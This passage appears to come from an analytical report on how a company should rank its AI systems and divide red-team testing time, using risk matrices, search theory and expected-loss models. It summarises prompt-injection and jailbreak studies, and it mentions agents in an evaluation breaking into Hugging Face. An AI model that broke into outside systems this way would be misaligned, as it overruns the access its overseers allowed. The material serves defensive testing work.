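The payments agent has the lowest change rating and the stalest results. A product of fixed ratings leaves out the date of the last test, so the chatbot scores 80 the day before its test and 80 the day after. A company that followed the score strictly would test the same few systems again and again. (A system that nobody has ever tested has no results to go stale, so the company should treat its chance as 100%.)

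The company should simply count the changes it knows about, which often arrive in batches. The formula is more useful for changes the company can't see. Narayanan and Nagaraj warn that a provider can update an agent's underlying model without the customer changing anything, leaving the customer's validation out of date. Aldridge and Krawciw imagine a hedge fund whose trading model has been retrained monthly for eighteen months and depends on a vendor's model the fund doesn't control. It is clear without a formula that the launch tests no longer describe what the fund is running.

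Narayanan and Nagaraj would suspend an agent when its underlying model changes and reinstate it only after it passes its tests again. Under this rule a change triggers a test, so change rate doesn't need to be in the score.

A stale result doesn't mean there is a new flaw. Suppose one relevant change in 20 introduces a serious flaw into the document assistant, and the last test left a 20% chance that it had missed one. If nobody has repaired anything since, the chance of a serious flaw after six months is

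**1 − 0.8 × exp(−0.5 × 6 × 0.05) = 31%**

If the developers had made no changes to the assistant, the chance would still be 20%. Six months of changes therefore raise the chance by about half, but moving the change rating from 1 to 3 triples the score. Multiplying by change rate is wrong here because changes add to an existing risk.

### A severe system with one low rating

Suppose the company also has an internal agent that tests and deploys its software. Staff give it the top rating of 5 for impact and autonomy and a 3 for change rate, but they rate its exposure 1 because only a few engineers can use it. It scores 5 × 1 × 5 × 3 = 75, behind the chatbot, the payments agent and even the document assistant. If staff rated its exposure 2, it would score 150 and lead the queue by a wide margin.

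A low exposure rating should lower the score if the only danger comes from outsiders, because few attempts lead to few losses. But an agent that runs a thousand tasks a night can misread an instruction or delete the wrong files without any outsider being involved. Every task is a chance for such a failure, however few people can log in.

In July 2026, agents in an internal OpenAI evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to the independent evaluator METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). An exposure rating based on public access would not have reflected that danger.

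This is easy to say afterwards. An assessor who knew that the evaluation involved hacking might have rated the other factors so high that the exposure rating made no difference. Internal systems that never hurt anyone don't get reported, so we can't tell from one incident how often a low exposure rating is misleading. The incident does suggest rating exposure twice, once for who can reach the system and once for what the system can reach, and using the higher rating.

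### Do raters agree?

Real ratings are imperfect, and people who rate the same thing often disagree. Hospitals have studied this more than AI companies have, because many hospitals use failure mode analysis.

Koh, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Real-time gated proton therapy*, had three medical physicists rate 96 ways a cancer treatment could go wrong. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 for perfect agreement and near 0 when the ratings have little in common. The physicists agreed well about severity, with values from 0.83 to 0.95 across the seven stages of treatment, but less consistently about the product of severity and the two other ratings, with values from 0.46 to 0.95.

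Three radiation therapists then rated 47 of the same failures, from two of the stages. For one stage, agreement about detection fell from 0.95 among the physicists to 0.39 among all six raters, and agreement about the product fell from 0.64 to 0.44. All six had received the same briefing on the scales. The physicists gave the danger from a patient's irregular breathing an average score of 207. Including the therapists lowered the average to 142, not far above the 125 that earlier radiotherapy studies had treated as acceptable. Six people at one hospital are a small sample, but a company whose security engineers all agree should probably still get ratings from the people who run the system.

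Whole teams can also differ in their ratings. In *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012) studied two teams from the same English hospital trust that separately analysed the use of two antibiotics. According to Westgard QC's *Is Risk Analysis Reliable?*, the second team rated the process's risks nearly four times as high as the first did.

Shebl and colleagues compared the teams' ratings with three years of incident reports. The teams expected most of the failures to happen at least once a month, while the staff who reported similar incidents mostly expected them about once a year. Neither team had listed omitted doses, the failure that staff reported most often. The correlation with the reports was 0.42 for severity and 0.77 for probability, and neither was statistically significant. Since 0.77 would be a strong correlation, the study probably compared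 too few failures to tell. Incident reports are also an imperfect standard because staff don't report everything.

Many organisations never find out how much their raters disagree. In *A technology‐specific risk analysis of surface guided radiation therapy*, two physicists scored each failure independently, then the team discussed the differences until it agreed on one score. Discussion may well have improved the scores, but the team did not formally record the differences, so a reader can't tell whether a score of 100 was unanimous or a compromise between 40 and 200.

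### Ratings of software flaws

CVSS, the severity rating that OWASP's formula starts from, has the same problem despite its detailed instructions. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023) asked 196 CVSS users to rate four software flaws each. One question, called Scope, is whether a flaw can affect anything beyond the component that contains it. For each of the five flaws the researchers analysed for Scope, about 60% of people gave one answer and 40% the other. The agreement coefficients were all below 0.1, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

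Nine months later, 59 of the participants rated the same flaws again, and 68% gave different severity ratings. Each participant rated four flaws, so the 68% may include people who changed only one rating. Wunder and colleagues had deliberately picked questions that experts found troublesome, so agreement may be better on the rest of the system.

Participants with more years of CVSS experience did not answer more accurately, but those who knew how the official documents treat particular cases did. About 30% of the participants had never read those documents. A company could therefore gain more from a page of worked examples for each rating level than from looking for more experienced raters.

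### Ratings of AI risk

Research on AI risk ratings is recent and patchy. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, shows that even defining the scale is hard. Its "severe" level stopped at a loss of $10 billion and its "catastrophic" level began at $100 billion, so a $50 billion loss fit neither.

Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (*Self-Service or Not?*, 2026) had 78 employees of a large company use an online tool to sort AI systems into the risk levels of the EU AI Act. People had trouble interpreting the legal definitions and working out what the law covered, and explanations and examples helped. In the first phase, 11 of them each classified a system from their own work, so the researchers could observe their difficulties but could not measure whether two people would give the same system the same level.

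Companies short of raters may turn to language models. *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (Pinto, Labaki and Miani, 2026) compared ratings from five models with those from 50 technology and security professionals. Both groups rated 18 scenarios from 0 to 10, all covering ordinary company cybersecurity risks rather than AI risks. The professionals averaged 3.60 and the models 1.94, but the two sets of averages tended to rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.81.

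Pinto and colleagues conclude that the models underestimate risk. That may be right, but the scenarios had no known correct ratings, so the professionals may instead have overestimated it. The professionals' ratings also had a standard deviation of 2.44, so if the ratings roughly follow a bell curve, two professionals chosen at random would typically differ by nearly three points on the same scenario.

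Language models agree more closely when the text contains clear clues. *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (2026) used several models to judge medical AI systems' answers to patients. It measured the judges' agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Alpha was between 0.53 and 0.71 for categories with recognisable wording, such as stated doses, but only 0.19 for high-risk medicines, which required clinical knowledge to judge. It was 0.48 for overall risk.

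Model ratings are more consistent on other tasks. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), four models that judged chatbots' replies to people at risk of suicide agreed with one another at 0.78, and each agreed with its own repeated ratings at 0.92 or more. But consistent ratings can still be inaccurate. When one of these models disagreed with clinicians, it most often judged a reply potentially very harmful when the clinicians considered it best practice.

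Errors in the other direction are more worrying for a testing queue. *Atlas of AI Risks* (2025) reports that experts agreed with a language model's EU AI Act risk levels for 90% of 138 AI uses. In the 14 disputed cases, the experts thought they had too little information to decide, while the model had rated the uses "low risk". A red team would want to examine these cases, but the model's ratings would have put them at the back of the queue.

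None of these studies had people rate AI systems on the company's four factors, so nobody knows how well raters would agree. Assuming that they would differ by one level on a five-point scale seems modest.

### What one level does to the score

The document assistant's score falls from 81 to 2⁴ = 16 if an assessor rates it one level lower on every factor, and rises to 4⁴ = 256 if an assessor rates it one level higher. The higher score is sixteen times the lower one, although each assessor differs from the original ratings by only one level per factor.

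If the errors are independent and each rating is equally likely to be one level too low, correct or one level too high, the extremes are rare. Of the 81 equally likely combinations, one gives 16 and one gives 256. But 42 give a score below 54 or above 108. Only 32 give a score above 80, so even if the other two scores stayed fixed, the document assistant would keep first place only about 40% of the time. The other two scores would also vary, each between 12 and 225.

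Errors are often not independent, because some people are more cautious than others about everything. This matters little if one person rates the whole portfolio. If a cautious assessor raises every rating by one level where the scale allows it, the document assistant scores 256 and the other two systems score 225 each, so the order stays the same. But if a cautious team rates the payments agent and a relaxed team rates the document assistant, the scores could be 225 and 16, and the ranking would reflect differences in the teams' caution as much as differences in risk.

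### Rating one's own system

The people who know a system best usually built it or depend on it, and they have reasons to want a low score, since a high one can delay a release and bring extra controls. Narayanan and Nagaraj propose that the business owner set an agent's impact rating and that the chief risk officer or a delegate countersign it. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) describes how the Act also relies on self-assessment, with companies classifying the AI systems they provide or deploy.

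When ratings are multiplied, understating a rating that is already low reduces the score most. If the owner of the payments agent lowers its impact from 5 to 4, its score falls from 80 to 64. Lowering its exposure from 2 to 1 instead halves the score to 40, and also lowering its change rate from 2 to 1 halves it again to 20. These changes are also easier to defend, because a reviewer will probably question a lower impact rating for a system that moves money before arguing about whether few people or very few can reach it. Narayanan and Nagaraj's cap on tool scores doesn't prevent this.

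People also choose answers to produce the score they think is right. One participant in the CVSS study admitted choosing an answer arbitrarily to force a low score. That participant probably believed the flaw deserved a low score, since several participants thought some of the flaws were too trivial to count as vulnerabilities, but the recorded answer was still false.

An owner may also avoid being rated at all. In *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis*, hospital staff proposed 19 topics for analysis over six months, and the person in charge of the unit or process decided whether to go ahead. Eleven analyses never took place. In seven cases the participants had no time, and in three the person in charge considered the analysis unnecessary and nobody else checked whether that was right.

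None of this is direct evidence that AI teams deliberately under-rate their systems, and some teams might over-rate them to get help from the testers. The company can limit both by basing as many ratings as possible on records instead of opinions. Access logs show how many people use a system, and release histories show how often it changes. Narayanan and Nagaraj propose automatically scanning agents' configuration files to list the model, tools and other agents each one depends on. The owner of the payments agent could still argue that its transfer tool is harmless, but would find it harder to leave the tool off the form.

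## Does a correct risk ranking say where to test?

Suppose the company knows each system's expected loss for the coming year and ranks the systems perfectly. The ranking still doesn't determine where the testers should go, because a test can remove only the part of a system's expected loss that comes from flaws the testers find and the developers then fix.

Here are some invented figures for the three systems.

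| System | Expected loss a year | Share from flaws nobody has found yet | Share of that loss a fix would prevent | Loss that testing could remove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, payments agent | £120,000 | 25% | 40% | £12,000 |
| A, chatbot | £50,000 | 60% | 50% | £15,000 |
| C, document assistant | £30,000 | 90% | 80% | £21,600 |

Most of the payments agent's loss comes from a weakness the company already knows about but hasn't fixed, so another test would mostly find it again. Nobody has looked closely at the document assistant, and its flaws would be easy to fix. The last column therefore ranks the systems in the opposite order from the first, although both are correct. The agent's £120,000 loss is still the company's biggest problem, but developers can do more to reduce it than testers can.

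The last column also assumes a test that finds everything and a company that acts on the results.

### When a result is worth having

The *value of information* is how much better someone can expect to do by learning something before making a decision. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new agent has a flaw that would cost £200,000 a year. The company's only remedy is to pay a clerk £30,000 a year to check the agent's work, which would prevent the whole loss. Without a test, the expected loss from running the agent unchecked is 0.2 × £200,000 = £40,000, so the company hires the clerk. With a perfect test, it would hire the clerk only if the flaw were there, at an expected cost of 0.2 × £30,000 = £6,000, so the test is worth £30,000 − £6,000 = £24,000.

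A test that finds the flaw 70% of the time is worth less. After a clean result, there is still a 7% chance of a flaw, with an expected loss of about £14,000, so the company does without the clerk. The company's average cost with this test is 0.14 × £30,000 + 0.06 × £200,000 = £16,200, which makes the test worth £13,800.

If the test finds the flaw only 25% of the time, it is worth nothing. A clean result leaves a 16% chance of a flaw and an expected loss of £31,600, so the company still hires the clerk, as it would after a bad result. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, make the general point that "information that cannot change decisions has no value", even when it makes predictions more accurate.

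The calculation changes if the developers can repair the flaw. If a repair would cost £5,000 once they knew what the flaw was, the weak test would save £25,000 in the 5% of cases where it found something, so it would be worth £1,250. A red team therefore has reason to ask a system's owners what they would do differently after a bad result. The owners may do nothing differently if the launch date can't move and the developers have left for another project.

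### Ten days and two systems

Deciding how long to test each system resembles a problem the US Navy faced in the Second World War. The Navy had to divide a limited amount of searching among several areas of sea, knowing that a searcher could pass through the right area and still miss the target. A red team has to divide tester-days among systems, much as the Navy divided flying hours among areas. *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability* (Hong, 2026) traces search theory to a Navy research group that wanted better ways to find hostile submarines. According to *A Survey of Allocation Models in Search Theory* (Engler, 1970), Bernard Koopman wrote up the group's results in 1946. Koopman (1957) later published a reworked version of material from a confidential report.

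A detection curve gives the probability of finding a flaw that is present as a function of the testing effort spent. The standard one in search theory is

**chance of finding the flaw in t days = 1 − exp(−at)**

where *a* is the detection rate. Braga (1974), in *An Introduction to Search Theory*, derives it for a searcher who moves about at random. In each short stretch of searching, the chance of success is proportional to the length of the stretch, whatever ground the searcher has already covered. With a rate of 0.2 a day, one day gives an 18% chance of finding the flaw and five days give 63%. Each day adds less than the one before, since the searcher increasingly goes over old ground. A perfectly methodical searcher would never overlap, and the curve would be a straight line up to 100%. Braga expects real searches to fall between the two.

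Now let *L* be the expected loss that finding the flaw would remove, allowing for the chance that there is no flaw. (Estimating *L* is a problem in itself.) The company wants to choose the days *t* for each system to maximise

**the sum of L(1 − exp(−at)) over all systems**

while keeping the total number of days within its budget.

After *t* days on a system, further work removes loss at a rate of *aL* exp(−*at*) per day, which is the marginal return. Suppose two systems both get some time, and one has a higher marginal return than the other. Moving an hour to it from the other system would increase the total, so the plan can't be the best one. In the best plan, marginal returns are therefore equal for all the systems that get any time. A system gets no time if its return at the very start, *aL*, is below that common level. If the common level is λ, each of the other systems gets

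**t = ln(aL ÷ λ) ÷ a**

days, and the company picks λ so that the days add up to its budget. Engler derives the same kind of threshold for areas of sea.

Suppose system P has *L* = 100 and a detection rate of 0.05 a day, while system Q has *L* = 60 and a rate of 0.2, with losses in thousands of pounds. P is riskier, but its flaw is harder to find. At the start, work on P removes 100 × 0.05 = 5 of loss a day and work on Q removes 60 × 0.2 = 12, so the testers should begin with Q. After 4.4 days, work on Q also removes only 5 a day, and from then on the testers should divide their time between the two systems.

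If the company has ten days and P gets *t* of them, the returns are equal when

**5 exp(−0.05t) = 12 exp(−0.2(10 − t))**

Taking logarithms gives 0.25*t* = 2 − ln(12/5) = 1.125, so P gets about 4.5 days and Q about 5.5. The marginal return on both is then about 4 a day.

| Plan | Days on P | Days on Q | Expected loss removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything on P, the riskier system | 10 | 0 | 39.3 |
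| Everything on Q | 0 | 10 | 51.9 |
| In proportion to L | 6.25 | 3.75 | 58.5 |
| Equal shares | 5 | 5 | 60.0 |
| Best division | 4.5 | 5.5 | 60.2 |

Testing only the top-ranked system removes about a third less loss than the best plan. The proportional split gets within 3% of the best plan without using the detection rates. An equal split does better still, and it uses neither the detection rates nor the ranking. Divisions close to the best one remove only slightly less loss because the marginal returns at the best division are equal, so moving an hour from one system to the other loses about as much as it gains.

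Braga found much the same with four equal areas of sea that had a 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% chance of containing the target. A fixed amount of searching had a 35% chance of success if the searcher put it all into the most likely area, 39% if they divided it equally, 44% if they divided it in proportion to the probabilities, and 46% with the best plan, which left out the least likely area.

The best split also depends on the budget. With four days, the company should spend all of them on Q, the lower-ranked system. With 30 days, it should spend 20.5 on P and 9.5 on Q. The company doesn't need to know its budget in advance, though. Braga points out that a searcher who always spends the next hour where it will do the most good will have divided the time in the best way whenever the search ends.

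### How far this depends on the numbers

The ranking performs poorly in the example of P and Q because the riskier system is also slower to test. If both had a detection rate of 0.1, spending all ten days on P, the top-ranked system, would remove 63.2, only 4% less than the 66.0 removed by the best division. The proportional division would remove 65.2.

Proportional sharing can also fail. If P's detection rate were 0.01, testing there would help very little, and the best plan would be to spend all ten days on Q, which would remove 51.9, compared with 37.7 under the proportional split. Proportional sharing works well when detection rates are fairly similar, or when the differences happen not to matter much, as in the first example.

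A wrong guess about the rates makes the allocation moderately worse. Suppose the company believes that both rates are 0.1 when they are really 0.05 and 0.2. It gives P 7.6 days and Q 2.4, and removes 54.7, which is 9% less than the best split would have. An equal split would also have removed more.

The model also assumes that testers are productive from the first hour, but they may need two days to get access to a system and learn how it works. With that delay on both P and Q, the best plan that tests both removes 42.9, while spending all ten days on Q removes 47.9. If 30 tester-days were spread over 30 systems, they could all go on preparation. The equal-returns rule fails here because it holds only when returns fall steadily from the start. In *Optimum Distribution of Effort*, de Guenin (1961) found that the exponential detection curve has "definite drawbacks" in some applications and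 worked out a method for curves of any shape.

The plans in the table are all fixed in advance, and a flexible team can do much better. Suppose both flaws certainly exist, so *L* is the full loss from each. If the testers work on Q until they find its flaw and spend any remaining days on P, they remove 75.5 on average, because they never spend a day looking for a flaw they have already found. Real systems can have several flaws, so finding one isn't always a good reason to stop testing there, but a manager will probably gain more by reviewing the plan every few days than by perfecting it at the start of the quarter.

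An unsuccessful search also helps show where to look next. In Braga's example, searching the most likely area for two hours without finding the target lowers the probability that it is there from 40% to 8% and raises the probability for the next area from 30% to 46%, so the searcher should move there.

Finally, the best plan is best only by the planner's own estimates. Hong shows that another plan can have a higher true chance of finding the target at every moment of the search. No method can guarantee the plan with the highest true chance, since it would have to know where the target was. Hong also shows that when experts disagree about where a target is, it can be better to make a plan from each set of estimates and then combine the plans than to merge the estimates first, as planners often do. A company whose security engineers and operators disagree about its systems could try both approaches.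 The choice matters less over a long enough search, because the true chance of detection approaches 100%.

### How quickly testers find flaws in AI systems

Some data from AI testing fit the exponential curve well. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, analysed repeated attempts to make AI models comply with 159 harmful requests. If each attempt at a request has a probability *p* of succeeding, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

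**1 − (1 − p)ᵏ**

which is the exponential curve with attempts in place of days. The results for individual requests followed it. But the average over all the requests approached 100% much more slowly, because a few requests almost never worked, and these made up more and more of what was left. The exception was a small model that eventually complied with every request.

A system with several flaws would behave like the average. Suppose half of its removable loss comes from flaws with a detection rate of 0.2 a day and half from flaws with a rate of 0.01. Ten days of testing would remove 48% of the loss, and ten more would remove another 10%. A team that fitted the simple curve to its first day's results would expect to remove 63% in the first ten days and another 23% in the next ten. It would stop after 20 days believing it had removed most of the loss, when 42% remained.

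Detection rates also differ more between systems than between P and Q. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (He and Zharmagambetov, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people tried to mislead AI agents with instructions hidden in material the agents read. They made 272,000 attempts against 13 models from leading developers, and 8,648 succeeded. Some attempts succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If every attempt against a model had the same independent chance of success, a tester would need about 138 attempts for an even chance of at least one success against Claude Opus 4.5 and about eight against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

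*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) comes closer to measuring a detection curve, because every puzzle it covers contained a secret for people to extract. Mulla, Dawson and colleagues analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on a platform run by their own company, Dreadnode. About 2% of attempts succeeded, but people who tried a puzzle solved it 49% of the time, mostly by persisting. The success rate per attempt was 28% for the easiest puzzle and 0.03% for the hardest. The hardest puzzle took up a quarter of all attempts, and only 14 of the 311 people who tried it solved it. A red team can likewise spend a quarter of its effort on a difficult system at the top of its list and find little.

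Mulla and colleagues also compared automated attacks with manual ones. People who used any automation on a puzzle solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for those who worked only by hand. Automated sessions averaged 473 attempts, compared with eight for manual ones. But manual solutions were faster, taking a median of 1.5 minutes against 11.6 for automated ones. Mulla and colleagues recognise that neither the success rates nor the times are a fair comparison. People mostly automated the harder puzzles, since few would write a program for one they could solve by hand in five minutes, and those who used automation may also have been more skilled.

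*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) gives two more reasons for caution. Human attackers range from beginners to experts, so their average performance is a poor guide to what a good one could do. An automated attempt also takes so much less effort than a human one that counting attempts can make an efficient tool look inefficient. For a company short of skilled people, the useful measure is findings per day of human time, including time spent setting up the tool and reading its output.

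More rounds of automated testing can reveal more failures. *SIRAJ* (2025) describes an AI model trained to attack agents over three rounds. Its success rate against GPT-5 kept rising when the researchers let it continue past three. The result of a test with a fixed number of rounds may therefore depend as much on that number as on how safe the system is.

Detection rates probably also change over time. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) found that attacks by one language model on another succeed less often, in a fairly predictable way, as the target becomes more capable relative to the attacker. It forecasts that any attacker of fixed ability, including a human, will become less effective as models improve. The experiments used only AI attackers, so the forecast for people is an extrapolation. If it is right, a company that upgrades its chatbot's model should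 expect testers to need more days to find an existing flaw, and should treat a clean result as weaker evidence that there are no flaws.

It is therefore risky to borrow a detection rate from someone else's tests. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) questions comparisons of attack success rates between red-teaming exercises, and cites Anthropic's description of red teaming as a "qualitative approach" that can come before quantitative evaluation. None of these studies measured how much expected loss a tester-day removes. A company could start measuring this by recording how many days each exercise took and on which day each finding came. After a few exercises, it might at least know which of its systems are like P and which are like Q, which was most of what it needed in the example.

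### One flaw in many systems

The examples so far assume that each system has its own flaws, but many AI products run on the same general-purpose base model. Suppose the company has five internal assistants built on one model, and a flaw in that model would cost it £20,000 in each of them. With a detection rate of 0.1 a day, testing any one assistant has an initial return of 0.1 × 20 = 2, in thousands of pounds a day. That is below the level of 4 in the plan for P and Q, so no assistant would get any testing time. But if one finding leads to a fix for all five, it is worth £100,000 and the initial return is 10, twice that of P.

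A ranked list puts all five assistants too low, and testers who follow it look for the same flaw five times once they reach them. Cox (2009), in *What's Wrong with Hazard‐Ranking Systems?*, argues that priority lists have this fault in general. When the benefits of different actions are uncertain but correlated, working down a list until the money runs out does not produce the best set of actions. Cox recommends choosing the whole set together, as an investor chooses a portfolio.

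Findings vary in how far they carry over to other scenarios and models. In the competition that He and Zharmagambetov describe, some general strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against several families of models. The organisers also published 95 attacks that worked on Qwen, a family of openly available models, but on none of the closed models.

Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that products built on the same model can have very different weaknesses, because so much depends on the software around the model. In one of their cases, an AI application for processing videos used an outdated version of an ordinary video tool, and an attacker could have used a specially made file to reach the company's internal systems. Testing the model alone would not have revealed this. The developers updated the tool and cut it off from the network. Any other product that used the same old version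 could have had the same flaw, whatever its model or risk score.

The company could therefore count the loss from a shared component once, across all the systems that use it, and list that component as a separate item in the plan. When testers find a flaw in one system, they can rerun the attack on the others that share the component, which takes little human time. Testers also need some days for retesting. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend repeated cycles of testing and repair, partly because a fix can introduce new problems.

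### Attackers who go elsewhere

A submarine might move, but it doesn't read the search plan. Attackers can sometimes work out what a company has tested and try something else. This problem came up in US counter-terrorism, where several methods for deciding what to protect used a product very like the company's:

**risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence**

Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, criticises the formula even when its inputs are probabilities and losses instead of ratings. Threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the probability that the attack succeeds, and consequence is the resulting harm.

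One criticism of the formula is that it ignores correlations between its factors. Suppose a system has equally common quiet and busy months, with one attack in a quiet month and nine in a busy one. An attack has a 10% chance of success in quiet months and 50% in busy ones, because the staff are overstretched. Multiplying the averages gives 5 × 0.3 = 1.5 successful attacks a month, but the true figure is (0.1 + 4.5) ÷ 2 = 2.3. A second system with the two chances of success swapped would also score 1.5, although its true figure is 0.7, less than a third of the first system's.

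Cox also objects that risks can't simply be added across targets, as when two systems hold copies of the same customer database. The most important objection for a red team is that the scores can't show how to allocate defences optimally. In *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011), Brown and Cox complain that the formula omits "bang-for-the-buck" information, meaning how much each possible set of actions would reduce the risk. This is the same gap as the missing detection rates for P and Q. Some methods score actions instead of targets. In *Improving Risk‐Based Decision Making for Terrorism Applications* (2009), Cox calls one such system, used for Navy facilities, a useful starting point, but warns about scores that ignore how threats depend on one another.

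Brown and Cox give a simple example of a ranking that becomes wrong once the attacker knows it. Experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. The attacker avoids the top two, because the defender will have prepared for them, and the bottom two, because they probably wouldn't work, and carries out the third. The attacks the experts thought most likely then have no chance of happening.

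The attacker doesn't have to see the ranking. In another of Brown and Cox's examples, an attacker can choose between plan A, with a 30% chance of success, and plan B, with a 60% chance. A successful attack would kill a million people. The defender can reduce this to 100,000 for one of the plans, or to 200,000 for both. B looks like the obvious choice for both sides. But suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work, and switches to A if it won't. Defending against B alone saves 540,000 lives on average, while dividing the defences saves

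**0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000**

Defending against B alone would be right if the attacker's research could not change the choice of plan. The best defense therefore depends as much on what the attacker can learn as on the probabilities. Anyone can experiment on a public chatbot for weeks, but few outsiders can do the same with a payments agent.

Brown and Cox quote a defense of the formula by Ezell and colleagues, who called expected consequences "a useful first-order indicator" of terrorism risk. Ezell and colleagues also objected that toy examples don't show the alternatives would work on real problems. Brown and Cox replied that one counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim. They are right that the formula can't be trusted to find the best allocation, but their examples don't show how often it leads to a bad one, which depends on how real attackers behave.

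An adaptive attacker can make it best to test only the top-ranked system, which was the worst plan in the earlier table. Suppose a single attacker can see how much expected loss P and Q could each still cause and will attack only the worse one. After the best plan in the table, P could still cause 79.9 and Q 20.0, so the attacker would choose P. If the company had instead spent all ten days on P, the figures would be 60.7 for P and 60 for Q, so the attacker could cause at most 60.7. Any other division of the ten days would leave P able to cause more than that.

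Few attackers know that much, and many of an AI system's failures involve no attacker. A customer who gets bad advice from the chatbot, for example, did not choose it for being less tested than the payments agent. The company could therefore use the first calculation for accidental harm and plan more defensively where it expects determined attackers. It could also reserve a few days for testing systems picked at random, so that attackers can't assume a low-ranked system will go untested.

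## Would expected-loss models do better?

An expected-loss model replaces ratings with estimates in real units, such as events per year and dollars per event. These estimates are on ratio scales, so the company can multiply them. The earlier examples treated such figures as known, but in practice somebody has to estimate them, and the case for these models depends on how well people can do that.

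### Building the model

The first step is to define each loss event specifically enough that an expert can try to estimate how often it will happen, such as "the payments agent sends a fraudster money that the bank can't recover" rather than "the payments agent is risky". The definition should also settle ambiguous cases, such as whether ten transfers to one fraudster in one night count as one event or ten.

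Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR), a framework for putting cyber risk into money, breaks each event down further:

**expected loss = threat event frequency × vulnerability × loss magnitude**

A threat event is an attempt, vulnerability is the chance that an attempt causes a loss, and loss magnitude is what one loss costs. If fraudsters try to trick the payments agent 50 times a year and one attempt in 500 works, the company can expect 0.1 loss events a year. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, call FAIR the most mature attempt to bring actuarial methods to cyber risk. But FAIR has the same form as the counter-terrorism formula that Cox criticised, and it goes wrong in the same way when its factors are correlated. Jackson and colleagues note that some FAIR-style models treat the factors as independent or nearly so.

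The second step is to estimate a range for each quantity. The risk analyst Douglas Hubbard asks experts for 90% ranges, which they expect to contain the true value nine times out of ten. The simplest version of his method can replace a risk matrix line by line. For each event, the expert gives the chance that it happens within a year and a 90% range for its cost.

Most people's ranges are too narrow, so Hubbard trains them first. They answer general-knowledge questions with 90% ranges, then count how many ranges contain the answer. A well-calibrated person would get five or fewer out of ten only about once in 600 quizzes, so someone who scores five is almost certainly overconfident. In another exercise, trainees choose between two bets with the same prize. The first wins if the answer falls inside their range, and the second is a spin of a dial that wins 90% of the time. Trainees who prefer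 the dial are less than 90% confident in their range and should widen it.

The third step is Monte Carlo simulation. For each of perhaps 10,000 simulated years, a computer picks a frequency from its range, uses it to generate a random number of events, picks a cost for each event and adds up the costs. The average of the yearly totals is the expected loss. The share of years with totals above $1 million is the chance of losing more than $1 million in a year, and plotting this share for every amount gives a *loss exceedance curve*. Krisper recommends comparing the curve with the organisation's risk appetite, which is the chance it is willing to accept of losing more than each amount.

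### The portfolio in dollars

Here are invented figures for the three systems, in dollars because the published models use them.

| System | Loss events a year | Loss per event | Expected loss a year | Product score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, chatbot | 12 | $5,000 | $60,000 | 80 |
| B, payments agent | 0.1 | $5 million | $500,000 | 80 |
| C, document assistant | 1 | $50,000 | $50,000 | 81 |

The payments agent's expected loss is more than eight times as large as either of the others. The document assistant, which had the highest product score, has the lowest expected loss.

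The mean doesn't describe a typical year, however. The payments agent costs nothing in nine years out of ten and at least $5 million in the tenth. If events arrive at random and each costs the amount in the table, the chances of losing more than a given amount in one year are:

| Loss in a year | A, chatbot | B, payments agent | C, document assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than $20,000 | 99% | 9.5% | 63% |
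| More than $70,000 | 23% | 9.5% | 26% |
| More than $1 million | Almost 0 | 9.5% | Almost 0 |

Each system comes first in one row, just as each came first under some recoding of the ratings. The codes were arbitrary, but a company can choose a row based on which losses it can bear. A company that would go bankrupt if it lost $1 million should look at the bottom row. If its directors will accept at most a 5% chance of such a loss, the payments agent is over the limit.

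This assumes that the company knows the agent has 0.1 loss events a year. Suppose it only knows that the frequency is between 0.01 and 1. At the bottom of that range, the agent's expected loss is $50,000, which ties it with the document assistant and puts the chatbot first. At the top, it is $5 million.

The company doesn't have to give up at this point. If it spreads its belief evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that 0.01 to 0.1 is as likely as 0.1 to 1, the chatbot has only a 4% chance of being the riskier system. The average frequency is

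**(1 − 0.01) ÷ ln(100) = 0.215 events a year**

which makes the agent's expected loss about $1.1 million. Being less sure of the frequency has more than doubled the estimate, although the middle of the range is still 0.1, because the high frequencies raise the average by much more than the low ones reduce it. An expert who gives a narrow range to look confident can therefore make a system seem safer.

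The company can also update its estimate as data arrive. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) recommends Bayesian methods for this, which combine an expert's initial estimate with the new data. Suppose the payments agent runs for two years without a loss event. That would be unlikely at a frequency of 1 a year (a 14% chance) but unsurprising at 0.1 (82%) or 0.01 (98%). The average frequency therefore falls from 0.215 to 0.128, and the expected loss falls to about $640,000. The ranking barely changes, because the chance that the chatbot is riskier rises only from 4% to 5%.

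### What researchers have estimated for AI

Most published models of this kind estimate the risk from criminals who use AI to attack other people's systems, rather than how often a company's own chatbot or agent will fail. They still show what happens when experts try to put numbers on AI risk.

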